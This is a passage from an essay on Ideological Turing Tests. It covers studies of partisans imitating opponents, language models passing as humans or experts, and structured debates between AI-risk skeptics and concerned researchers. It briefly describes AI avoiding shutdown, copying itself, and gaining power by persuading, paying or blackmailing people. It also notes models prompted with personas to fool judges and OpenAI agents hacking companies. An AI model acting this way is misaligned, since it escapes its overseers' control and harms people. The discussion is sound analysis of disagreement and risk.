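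Hawks rejected 16 of the doves' 40 imitations as too extreme, compared with 11 of 40 statements by fellow hawks. Doves rejected 9 of the hawks' 40 imitations, compared with 8 of 40 statements by fellow doves. The doves exaggerated the typical hawk's views, while the hawks showed only a weak tendency to exaggerate the typical dove's. Dawes and his colleagues thought people might overlook signs of moderation in their opponents because moderate views are harder to take in, or might exaggerate because it makes their opponents easier to dismiss.

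Mike Yeomans's *The Straw Man Effect* reports a clearer failure. According to Mastroianni and colleagues, people in the study did a poor job of pretending to support or oppose Obamacare, the American health insurance law. Mastroianni and colleagues suggest that the result may differ from Brand's because of the issue or the form of the task. The issue seems a plausible reason, since Obamacare is a complicated law and someone can know which party likes it without knowing what its supporters or critics say about insurance.

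Bryony Payne and her colleagues in London and Oxford tested how well 256 Americans could predict what an opponent thinks, in a study described in Nautilus' *We're Bad at Understanding Our Political Opponents* (2024). Participants saw how a stranger had responded to one statement about values, such as whether marriage between a man and a woman is sacred, and then predicted the same person's response to others. They were right just over half the time about people who had agreed with them, but only 39% of the time about people who had disagreed. They were almost equally confident about both groups, putting their chances of being right at 74% and 72%. Participants could pay to see more of a stranger's responses, and they bought at least as much information about those who disagreed with them, but still misjudged them.

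Part of this gap may have nothing to do with understanding, because someone who assumes that everybody shares his opinions will predict like-minded people better than others. Still, the result fits with the ITT studies. A Democrat can write a convincing paragraph as a Republican by giving the two or three most common Republican reasons, but predicting one Republican's views on ten subjects requires knowing which opinions tend to go together and how often they don't. Similarly, an outsider who can pass for a member of an alignment camp may be unable to predict what Yudkowsky or Christiano will say about a new proposal.

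### What arguing the other side does to the arguer

An ITT also requires people to spend time arguing for a view they reject, and this may change them. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, studied 203 students at an American university. The researchers randomly assigned each student to argue for or against their own opinion on an issue such as abortion law. In the debate version, 151 students prepared for 25 minutes and then argued in pairs in an anonymous chat for another 25. Both students in a pair held the same opinion, so one of them was always pretending to disagree. In the writing version, 52 students each wrote an essay of about 300 words. Other students judged who was pretending and who had the better argument, and a student had to win on both counts to earn the main bonus.

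The researchers measured how warmly students felt towards people who disagreed with them on the issue, and the students' own position on it. They measured both before the task, immediately after it and again two to six weeks later. The table gives the average changes, in standard deviations, for students who argued against their own opinion. Positive numbers mean warmer feelings or a shift in opinion towards the other side.

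| Task | Feelings, immediately | Feelings, weeks later | Position, immediately | Position, weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing for the other side | 0.45 | −0.15 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Debating for the other side | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

Writing had the larger immediate effect on feelings, but by the follow-up its effect was not clearly different from zero, while the effect of debating was still detectable. Positions changed more than feelings did, and the change lasted in both versions.

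The contrast between writing and debating is uncertain. The researchers did not randomly assign students to debate or write; they ran the debates in 2023 and the writing sessions a year later, and the writing group was small. They did not have enough data to show that one version changed feelings more than the other. They also could not show that debaters who argued against their own opinion warmed to their opponents more than debaters who defended it. The lasting effect of debate may therefore come partly from the 25-minute exchange with someone arguing the opposite case, which both students in a pair experienced. Students could also use language models to prepare, so some may have done less of the imagining themselves.

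Students whom the judges found authentic did not change more than the others. If imitation helps people feel better about their opponents, the benefit seems to come from the attempt rather than from doing it well. The shift in positions also somewhat supports Hannon's worry that imagining an outlook makes it seem more reasonable. The students moved most of a standard deviation after less than an hour of arguing a case the researchers had picked. If skeptics wrote essays as pessimists and then became more worried about AI, the exercise could explain some of the change, regardless of how good the pessimists' arguments were.

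### A hundred words without questions

A reader of the study by Mastroianni and colleagues objected that it was not really a Turing test. The reader argued that anyone can write "I am a Republican" and that writing a paragraph is not very different. In the reader's view, a real test would let judges ask why the writer holds the belief and how he responds to contrary evidence.

The two large studies contain some evidence for this objection. In Collins's games, people who had spent years in contact with a group were better at pretending to belong to it. In the American study, people who lived among the other party's supporters did hardly any better than people who did not, and strong partisans did as well as weak ones. No demographic or social difference that the researchers checked changed performance by more than five percentage points. In the British study, people who often read about a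 topic or discussed it with opponents were no more likely to pass. On veganism they were less likely to pass by the absolute standard, though that may be because vegans talk about veganism more than other people and faced the harder raters.

One explanation is that everybody already has enough exposure. Americans hear about both parties constantly, just as colour-blind people hear about colour all their lives, so a few more conversations with Republicans would add little. Another is that the test is so easy that understanding a view beyond its slogans doesn't improve the score. Both could be true, but if the second is, passing is weak evidence that someone understands the view well.

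Mastroianni and colleagues accept that a longer statement or a conversation might expose more pretenders. But they point out that many people would find it hard to write 1,000 convincing words about their own beliefs, that judges might not know what to ask, and that everybody might look suspicious under questioning. The blind judges in the Cardiff experiments did know what to ask. It is less clear whether ordinary Democrats would know how to question someone pretending to be a Democrat, because being a Democrat involves much less shared experience than being blind.

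The short tests rule out the idea that Democrats can only imagine Republicans as cartoon villains. If that were so, their imitations should have sounded like it, especially to Republicans. But people can know the respectable version of an opponent's case and still think badly of the opponent. A Democrat could write a sincere-sounding paragraph about limited government and privately believe that most Republicans have uglier motives. That may be why surveys keep finding that partisans misjudge each other, although Mastroianni and colleagues offer two other reasons. People may answer surveys unkindly to express dislike, and researchers may choose questions on which they expect to find mistakes.

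### From party politics to a small technical dispute

Most people know the common arguments of both American parties before they enter a study, but few outside AI research have heard a pessimist explain why a model that behaves well in training might behave differently later, or know the camp's terms for this. Outsiders would therefore probably do much worse at imitating an alignment camp than Democrats did at imitating Republicans, and some would fail only because they lacked the vocabulary. Caplan had the same fear about political slang. In Econlib's *How to Make Me Lose an Ideological Turing Test*, he wrote that he might find a 1930s liberal easier to imitate than a current one, because he didn't know the modern equivalent of "unscrupulous money changers".

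However, a pretender can learn vocabulary quickly. Someone who spent a week reading a camp's best-known essays could probably write 100 words that would convince a judge who relied on jargon. In a small technical dispute, a short written test is therefore likely to pass people who have only learned the terms and fail people who understand the ideas but don't know the terms.

The vegetarian test is the best comparison for alignment researchers, who already know the vocabulary of every camp. Its writers belonged to the same community and shared its habits of argument. The oddness of the texts confused one judge, since vegetarians on LessWrong might worry about wild animal suffering and omnivores might look forward to lab-grown meat. Members could imitate both kinds of writer, which an outsider would have struggled to do. Another judge thought diet was easier to fake than religion or politics,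 because a thoughtful omnivore would need to change only one or two opinions to argue as a vegetarian.

Christiano and Yudkowsky may differ little in this sense. If Christiano wrote 100 words as a pessimist, he could reverse his position on whether humans can check an AI's work and keep much of the rest of his view. The judges would probably believe him, but this would not show whether Christiano could reproduce the judgment that Yudkowsky says he can't teach.

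Anyone who ran such a test between AI alignment camps would also have trouble finding genuine writers the judges couldn't identify. Pessimists might recognise Yudkowsky's prose, as one judge in the vegetarian test recognised his own entry, so the organiser would need to edit entries for style or recruit less famous members of the camp.

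## Language models as imitators of experts and partisans

A language model learns to talk almost entirely from written text. It has never climbed a rock or voted, and nobody has to assume it believes what it writes. So if it passes a test, that test doesn't require practical experience, and perhaps doesn't require conviction either.

### Passing as a person

*Who are you?* (2026) describes a game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. Players who talked to a model identified it as one only 60% of the time.

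PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* describes a 2025 experiment in which Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen used the harder version of Turing's test. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was human. The researchers gave some models a detailed prompt to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With that prompt, judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real human in 73% of games and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B in 56%. Without the persona, the rates fell to 36% and 38%. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was chosen in 23%.

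With GPT-4.5, judges were right only 27% of the time, an identification ratio of −0.46. They could tell the players apart but usually mistook the model for the human. The persona improved the model's results without adding to its knowledge, so much of its success came from style. Jones thinks most people could get these models to pass, since he says in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* that prompting them to do so is relatively easy.

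Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finland because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language. In an earlier imitation game, even the children of Somali immigrants, who had grown up in Finland, had also found it hard to pass as majority Finns. To limit their own influence, the researchers had ChatGPT write the role prompt, which described a Finn aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, forgets details and sometimes dodges questions. Then 36 people questioned ChatGPT 5.2 and another participant side by side.

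In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, a ratio of 0.03. The model passed by the researchers' criterion. But with only 36 judges, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.30 to 0.36. At the upper end, judges would be right about two times in three.

The judges' reasons are more informative than the score. One judge asked what advice the players would give their 10-year-old selves. The human said to start exercising earlier and buy Bitcoin at 18. The model offered vague reassurance in colloquial Finnish, and the judge took it for the human because of the slang and a missing comma. Judges cited colloquial language in 23 of their 178 verdicts on single questions, always as a sign of a human, and only 2 of those verdicts were correct. Language had been the most reliable clue in earlier games between people. These judges knew how Finns talk,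 but their idea of what a model could write was outdated.

### Judges who know the subject

These results are weak evidence of whether a model can pass as an expert, because passing as human requires no specialist knowledge. In an early test of this, Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained GPT-3, a 2020 model, on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writing and put ten philosophical questions to both the model and Dennett. For each question, judges saw Dennett's answer among four from the model. The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked his answer 51% of the time, while the researchers had expected 80%. On two questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

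The experts scored 51%, whereas guessing among five answers would give 20%. Under the signal-detection model that Arsal and colleagues used, that is about as good as being right 77% of the time when choosing between two answers. Another 302 people, readers of philosophy blogs, did about as well as the experts, while 98 members of the public scored near chance. GPT-3 is long out of date, so the experts' success is weak evidence about current models. The gap between the blog readers and the public still suggests that judges need some familiarity with a subject but not necessarily a career in it.

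In *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, a pilot study by Segersven and Arminen (2025), climbers also questioned a model. They could ask anything they thought would separate ChatGPT-4 from a fellow climber. The model passed in several areas of conversation and was good on slang and facts, but it could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. This fits the view that some knowledge comes only from practice. It could also be that climbers rarely write about what fear on a rock face is like, in which case the model lacked relevant text rather than bodily experience. It would have been useful to test someone who had never climbed but had spent years talking to climbers, since Collins's theory predicts that this person would pass.

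*IMPersona* (2025) used people's text messages to set up models that impersonated them, then tested the models on their friends and acquaintances instead of experts. According to *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), the best predictors of whether the imitation would be detected were how often the pair texted and previous use of AI. Judges in Finland, too, needed to understand both the person being imitated and the machine.

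Evidence on partisans is weaker. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) examined whether models could stay in character as people with various political views during a debate. The models kept to their assigned ideology more firmly when challenged, but also produced more extreme material. Another language model scored the answers, which is a poor substitute for asking partisans, given that GPT-4 once accepted a crude parody of a Democrat as genuine. An answer can closely match a persona's description and still seem like a caricature to a real conservative, as the doves' imitations did to the hawks in 1972.

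### Collins on language models

Collins has argued for decades that people can learn a practice through language. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he says that language models come nearer to human socialisation than any earlier kind of AI, but objects that they miss its first stage. A small child learns to talk within a family that calls the same thing by the same name every time, and Collins speculates that the idea of truth comes from this. A model learns first from the internet, where cranks and experts write equally fluent prose. Its makers then try to correct the result by having people rate its answers, which Collins calls retrospective socialisation.

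His argument doesn't depend on consciousness. He imagines a newborn who can miraculously read and is raised entirely on the internet, and he thinks this child, though conscious, wouldn't form a stable picture of the world either. The argument also doesn't depend on the lack of a body, which was the issue in the debate over Madeleine.

A referee told Collins that the paper was out of date before it appeared. Collins admitted in reply that he would have no hope of passing an imitation game as an AI specialist, but he claimed the right to criticise the field because he is an expert on human knowledge, which AI tries to reproduce. This defence is reasonable, and economists or psychologists who criticise the pessimists but could not pass as one of them can use it too.

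Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, add that models have no access to the closed groups where specialists learn which papers to ignore. When a physics professor attacked the standard design of gravitational wave detectors, for instance, specialists dismissed the paper partly because they had never heard of the author or the journal and recognised it as a familiar kind of crank attack on relativity. Collins and Thorne admit that a model might reach similar judgments from written sources. Asking models to sort fringe papers from mainstream ones would test this.

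This objection is weaker for AI alignment than for physics. Pessimists have done much of their arguing in public posts and comment threads, which models can read. Empiricists inside AI companies have done more of theirs in private, so a model might imitate Yudkowsky better than it imitates a researcher whose opinions appear mostly in internal messages.

Collins has kept to this position. *More Problems of Large Language Models in Comparison with Human Knowledge* (2026), which he wrote with Thorne and two others, sorts the failures of language models into 13 kinds and traces them mainly to where the models get their information. One problem is a "response imperative", which Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026) describes as a tendency to answer whether or not there is a reliable basis for the answer. This is a serious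 fault in an adviser but may do little harm in an imitation game, where every pretender has to answer.

By Collins's own standard, a person who passes an imitation game has interactional expertise, so he seems bound to say the same of a machine that passes. Collins and Thorne avoid the question by calling the models "at worst, astonishingly convincing zombies", meaning things that appear to understand but may not, and then looking for cases where this appearance fails. This is consistent with Collins's standard, because a question that a model fails shows that it hasn't passed.

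Collins and Thorne's conclusion that the intelligence "is in the humans" is harder to defend. They argue that models depend on what people have already worked out. But Collins's fluency in gravitational wave physics depended on the physicists in the same way, and he does not conclude that all the understanding was theirs. Collins and Thorne come close to conceding the parallel when they imagine a model joining the physicists' conversations and learning as Collins did. They say it would then lack what Collins lacks, a general apprenticeship in physics.

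### The dilemma

Suppose pessimists questioned a model and could not tell its answers from Nate Soares's. If the model understands pessimism, text alone can convey that understanding, and the years of conversation that Collins prescribes are not strictly necessary. If it doesn't, passing the test doesn't require understanding, so a human skeptic who passes may not understand pessimism either.

The first conclusion would be less useful to a human reader than it sounds. A person who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for 50 years would get through

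250 × 60 × 8 × 365 × 50 ≈ 2.2 billion words.

Meta trained Llama-3.1-405B on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. That much text might teach a model things about a camp that a person wouldn't learn from a week of reading its best-known essays. But the text also includes a great deal of recorded conversation, so a model that passed as a member of the camp would not show that essays alone are enough to learn this.

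Ned Block's Blockhead is a well-known illustration of the second conclusion. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes it as an imaginary machine whose programmers have stored a good answer to anything a judge might ask. Blockhead would pass any test of conversation while plainly understanding nothing. Nobody could build it, though, because there are far too many sensible strings of words to store. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000<sup>20</sup>, or 10<sup>80</sup>, strings of 20 words, most of them nonsense, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. A real model has to construct answers to questions it hasn't seen before, so it must have learned patterns that hold across cases. Those patterns are more than Noah Smith had when he copied an answer from an Austrian-school website, but whether they amount to understanding is still disputed.

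### Longer questioning and unfamiliar cases

The evidence is mixed on whether longer interrogation exposes a model. In one game with no time limit, all but one of the participants identified GPT-4-Turbo, an older model. In the Finnish games, which also had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, judges were undecided in 24% of their verdicts on single questions and 8% of their final verdicts, but in both they were right about as often as they were wrong. However, each judge asked only about five questions, so the questioning was not very thorough despite the length of the games.

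Unfamiliar cases look more promising. In April 2025 Collins and Thorne gave 20 models a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the players are survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 gave the usual answer, which is to switch boxes. All ten people who answered the same question considered that a survivor might prefer a goat to a car, in which case the contestant should not switch.

The comparison was not quite fair. The researchers had just explained the original puzzle to the people, so the apocalypse stood out as the change, while the models saw only the new version. They also discarded four of the 14 human replies, two of them because they gave an answer without reasons. And advising a contestant to switch is correct if the car is still the prize.

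Collins and Thorne predicted that models would soon solve the puzzle because people would write about it. They explain an earlier improvement the same way. In 2023 ChatGPT missed that a contestant could see the car through glass doors, but it stopped making this mistake after the example had circulated online. But by then ChatGPT could also handle a variant Collins devised, in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, and he and Thorne admit they don't know how. A model's success can't count against their theory if they attribute every success to human writing.

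Collins and Thorne also claim that models fail as soon as a question has no precedent in the written record. That is no longer true in general, since language models have proved theorems that nobody had proved before. They could reply that mathematics has agreed rules, and they do allow that machines may contribute to such fields. Alignment has no agreed rules, so a new proof in mathematics doesn't show that a model would judge a new safety scheme the way Yudkowsky would.

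A fair test would need unpublished cases that genuine members of the camp also answer. An organiser could also use a model to screen the questions, dropping any that it answers as convincingly as the members do. This would remove questions that can be answered from familiar text. But if the model did understand the camp, the screening would also remove good questions, and the organiser could not easily tell.

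The best way to resolve the dilemma is to ask how often each kind of contestant passes without understanding. A model may be able to pass by drawing on trillions of words, but an unaided person can't, so a person's pass can still be good evidence of understanding even if a model's is not. Organisers would have to supervise contestants or question them in person, because a skeptic who can consult a model during a written ITT could submit its answers without understanding them.

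## Structured exchanges between people worried about AI and skeptics

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has organised two long exchanges between people worried about AI and skeptics. In a 2022 tournament, participants had to predict each other's forecasts, which tests whether someone can predict a rival camp's judgments. In a smaller project in 2023, participants had to summarise each other's arguments, which is a restatement check. Neither exchange was an ITT, because everybody argued as themselves.

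### Predicting other people's forecasts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts on dangers such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, or superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years). The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Participants discussed their forecasts in teams and could earn money by persuading others. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds.

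The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward good forecasts, so they used reciprocal scoring, which *Improving judgments of existential risk* describes as challenging top forecasters to predict each other's judgments. Participants could earn bonuses for predicting what the others would say, even if the others turned out to be wrong.

Participants worried about AI seem to have been worse at predicting other people's forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

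This doesn't necessarily mean that skeptics understood their opponents better, because people with low estimates have an advantage on such a test. Suppose everybody assumes that others agree with them. A superforecaster who puts the risk at 0.38%, the superforecasters' median, will guess that the experts do too, and will miss the experts' median of 3% by less than three percentage points. An expert who puts the risk at 25% will miss the superforecasters' median by almost 25 points. Neither has understood anything about the other group, but the expert's error is much larger. The difference is smaller if errors are measured as ratios, but the expert is still wrong by a factor of 66 and the superforecaster by a factor of 8.

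The numbers may also mean different things to different people. When the organisers surveyed the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower if people answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than in percentages. An institute staff member thought experts and superforecasters were probably less prone to this. Still, someone could understand another person's outlook but misjudge their number, or guess the number correctly without knowing the reasons for it.

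Karger and colleagues think participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on long-range questions, where nobody could soon prove them wrong. They point out that strong proponents of AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. The same pattern would appear if the proponents expected the danger to arrive late, but that expectation is a weaker explanation for their mistakes about other people's forecasts.

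By 2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more badly. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when one did. But across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views of long-run risk. Among these participants, a forecasting contest like the one Christiano offered Yudkowsky would therefore not have shown whose view of the long run to trust.

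Participants had their own explanations for why so few people changed their minds. One said he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought recent AI advances were hype, and he was unprepared to argue with them. Another, on a team of a dozen mostly anonymous users, recalled waiting more than a week for comments, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion, which also covered a dozen other questions, was not enough to absorb them.

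### Eight weeks of discussion

The institute designed its next project partly to see whether these complaints explained the result. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration. In this format, opponents work together, often with a neutral moderator, to find out why they disagree. The project ran in April and May 2023 with eleven skeptics and eleven "concerned" participants.

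The skeptics came from the 2022 tournament, where they had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them.

The concerned group's first estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100 ranged from 4% to 65%, far below the near-certainty that Yudkowsky expresses, so the group was not the same as the pessimist camp. Its median of 25% was closer to Christiano's estimate of the chance of losing control to AI, although that is a different event. The researchers counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years as an existential catastrophe. They would not have counted a future in which AI took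 power but left people alive and prosperous, though many people in alignment would consider that a disaster.

The skeptics did most of the preparation. They read Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century* and related material on AI risk, and most also attended three question sessions with experts from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The skeptics also spent more time, a median of 80 hours compared with 31 for the concerned group.

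Most of the discussion took place on a private online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with a member of the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The institute's staff moderated about 35 of these one-hour calls and stepped in on the forum when arguments became combative.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the start | Range at the end |
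|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The medians moved slightly closer together, but mostly for reasons other than the two sides persuading each other. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected, following the release of GPT-4 that March. Only one gave a reason that sounds like a skeptic's argument, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Not counting one who corrected a typing mistake, five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. The skeptics' average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

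People who take part in adversarial collaborations often find it hard to say whether they changed their minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. Some scholars credited joint studies that had shown when each side's intuition held, but nobody could run such a study on what AI will do by 2100.

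### How the researchers judged understanding

Rosenberg and colleagues first considered whether the disagreement had persisted because the two groups didn't understand each other. They found "moderate evidence" against this, mainly from an end-of-project survey that asked for each side's three best arguments. The researchers sorted the answers into lists, compared each group's own arguments with its opponents' version of them, and judged the lists similar enough to show that each side understood the other's views well.

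The researchers report no scores and no outside raters, and they did not ask participants to rate their opponents' summaries. Their survey asked what participants thought of the other group in general, but did not ask directly whether they felt understood. Seven of the eleven skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned group, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the eleven concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied with the skeptics, and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Some participants added that the other group was misunderstanding their arguments.

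As a rough check based on the published lists, the table shows each side's own arguments and whether they also appear in the other side's list. One of these arguments, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different goals would tend to adopt the same sub-goals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

| Side | Argument in its own list | In the other side's list? |
|---|---|---|
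| Skeptics | Many things would have to go wrong by 2100 | Yes |
| Skeptics | Killing everyone is hard | Yes |
| Skeptics | Theory deserves little weight without real examples | Yes |
| Skeptics | Humans will probably solve alignment and control | Roughly |
| Skeptics | There is little evidence that AIs will want to harm large numbers of people | No |
| Skeptics | 2100 is too soon for AI that dangerous | No |
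| Concerned | Survival requires many things to go right | No |
| Concerned | Past frequencies are a poor guide to a transformative technology | Yes |
| Concerned | AI progress is fast | Yes |
| Concerned | Instrumental convergence is likely | Yes, as something that "may be" likely |
| Concerned | Alignment is hard and unsolved | Yes |
| Concerned | Competition makes AI developers careless | Yes |

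By this count, the skeptics reproduced five of their opponents' six arguments and the concerned group reproduced four. The difference is consistent with extra hours and reading having helped, but the counts are too small to prove it. The concerned group left out arguments about the speed of AI development and the likelihood of dangerous goals, which Rosenberg and colleagues later name as two of the main causes of the whole disagreement.

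The gap may partly reflect how the researchers grouped the answers. One concerned participant said that killing everyone would probably require an AI that wanted to, and another said the skeptics' most helpful point was how long it might take to integrate AI into the economy, but neither point became a heading in the concerned group's list. A reader of the institute's summary noticed that the skeptics had missed the argument that survival requires many things to go right. But the report quotes only one concerned participant making that argument, in three words, so the skeptics may not have heard it often.

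The skeptics, much more than the concerned participants, thought a good argument for concern was that people should take precautions against a disaster even if it is unlikely. Some may have been steelmanning, since the survey asked for the best arguments, and a person who puts the risk at 0.1% will naturally prefer an argument that works for small risks. The concerned participants needed this argument less because they thought the risk was large.

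All of this tested whether participants could restate the other group's views. Everyone knew who was writing, and participants never had to answer an unfamiliar question as a member of the other group. The researchers also had no comparison group, such as skeptics who had only read a summary of the debate, so it is impossible to tell how much of the skeptics' success came from eight weeks of discussion.

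One skeptic, whom the report calls Blake, came closer to an ITT by writing the concerned side's case in its own voice. Writing as one of them, he complained that the skeptics, "their smug dismissiveness notwithstanding", had given no convincing reason to ignore instrumental convergence. Writing as a skeptic, he complained that the concerned participants spent too much time in silos gaming out disaster scenarios. A researcher could easily turn these answers into a blinded test by removing the names, mixing the skeptics' versions of the concerned case with the real ones, and asking new concerned judges to pick out the skeptics' versions. Like the written ITTs on party politics, this test would be weak because a single sentence gives a judge very little evidence.

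### Looking for cruxes

The collaboration's main task was to find cruxes that would be resolved by 2030. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned 33 of them into forecasting questions meant to take participants about ten minutes each, and selected four for longer study.

For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then worked out what each person should believe if it did not happen. One question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, would halve their estimates of existential risk by 2030. A concerned participant called Riley put the chance of this at 20%. Riley's estimate of catastrophe was 30% overall and 15% if the researchers changed their minds, so if they did not, it should be

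(0.30 − 0.20 × 0.15) / 0.80 ≈ 0.34.

Riley expected to learn something whatever the five researchers said, while Claire, a skeptic, would have kept her estimate at 0.0000001%. By the study's measure, settling this question would be expected to widen their disagreement by about 10%. Of the nine skeptics who answered the question, seven would not have changed their estimates. One of them explained that alignment researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

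This was one of the most informative questions for the concerned group. Collins considers knowing whose opinion to take seriously part of understanding a field. A concerned participant who had followed Christiano's work for years might have good reasons to treat his change of mind as evidence, while a skeptic could summarise all his arguments and still not know how much weight to give it. The skeptics may still be right, since the concerned group may be trusting the wrong people, but a list of arguments does not capture this difference in judgment.

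The best question for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The median concerned participant gave this finding a 25% chance and the median skeptic 1%. But the researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce a typical disagreement by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

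That number could be small even if the skeptics were open to changing their minds. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of later raising it to 1%, because a one-in-ten chance of a 1% risk already comes to 0.1%. In *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, said the skeptics would go from 0.1% to about 1% if METR made such a finding. They thought the finding so unlikely, however, that this roughly tenfold increase hardly affected the average.

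In general, the skeptics said that real demonstrations would move them more than theory. The OpenAI agents that hacked other companies in the summer of 2026 demonstrated harmful behaviour, though not the finding described in the METR question. Asking the same eleven skeptics for new estimates would show whether they respond to evidence as they said they would. Concerned participants could also try to predict those estimates first, which would test their understanding of skeptics better than another round of summaries.

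The researchers also asked how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The concerned participants' estimates ranged from 15% to 75% and the skeptics' from 0.1% to 11.2%, so an interrogator in an ITT could have told these two groups apart perfectly by asking for a number, but a pretender could easily memorise a suitable one. A further question, about how such growth would affect the risk of catastrophe, requires more thought, but the concerned group was divided on it. Six members thought growth would be a sign of lower risk, for example because it would show that people could control powerful AI, and five thought it would be a sign of higher risk. Because of this split, the answer alone could not have exposed a pretender, although the reasons given for it might have.

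### What remained after the arguments

The two groups agreed about more than their forecasts for 2100 suggest. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned group. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that at least one of several disasters would happen in the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. The groups differed more on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this in 2045 and the median skeptic in 2450, though three skeptics answered "never".

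The skeptics expected a long delay between AI that can do most mental work and AI that can dominate the world. They thought some important tasks would still need humans, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would lag behind software. The concerned group expected AI to speed up AI research and thought it could act in the physical world by persuading, paying or blackmailing people.

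Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the remaining dispute to differences that go beyond AI. Skeptics tended to start from the view that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants started from the extinction of large mammals after humans arrived, and expected a more intelligent newcomer to be dangerous by default. Concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which skeptics considered a poor way to predict the future.

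Two calculations show why the starting point matters so much. If extinction needs five separate things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance, its probability is 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 3%. If survival needs five separate things to go right, each with a 90% chance, its probability is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59%, which leaves a 41% chance of disaster. A person can follow both calculations perfectly and still not know which outcome to treat as needing explanation.

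Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about what the difference over theory meant. One asked whether concerned people also trusted long chains of reasoning on other subjects, since otherwise they might be making an exception for an idea they liked. Another suggested that they had to rely on such reasoning, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain it step by step, while a skeptic can point out that nothing similar has ever happened. A third accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason to make them. This reader thought it significant that people chosen for their skill at prediction had not been persuaded.

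Researchers could test the second reader's explanation by giving the same people a subject on which the roles are reversed, so that the skeptics have to predict the break with history. The institute wants to know whether the difference persists in other debates. If it does, learning the concerned group's intuitions about AI may require learning how the group generally decides when to trust a theory.

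### Too little time, or the wrong people

Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding was the main reason for the disagreement, but they allow that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach. Karger was more doubtful in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, saying that participants had spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have made them agree.

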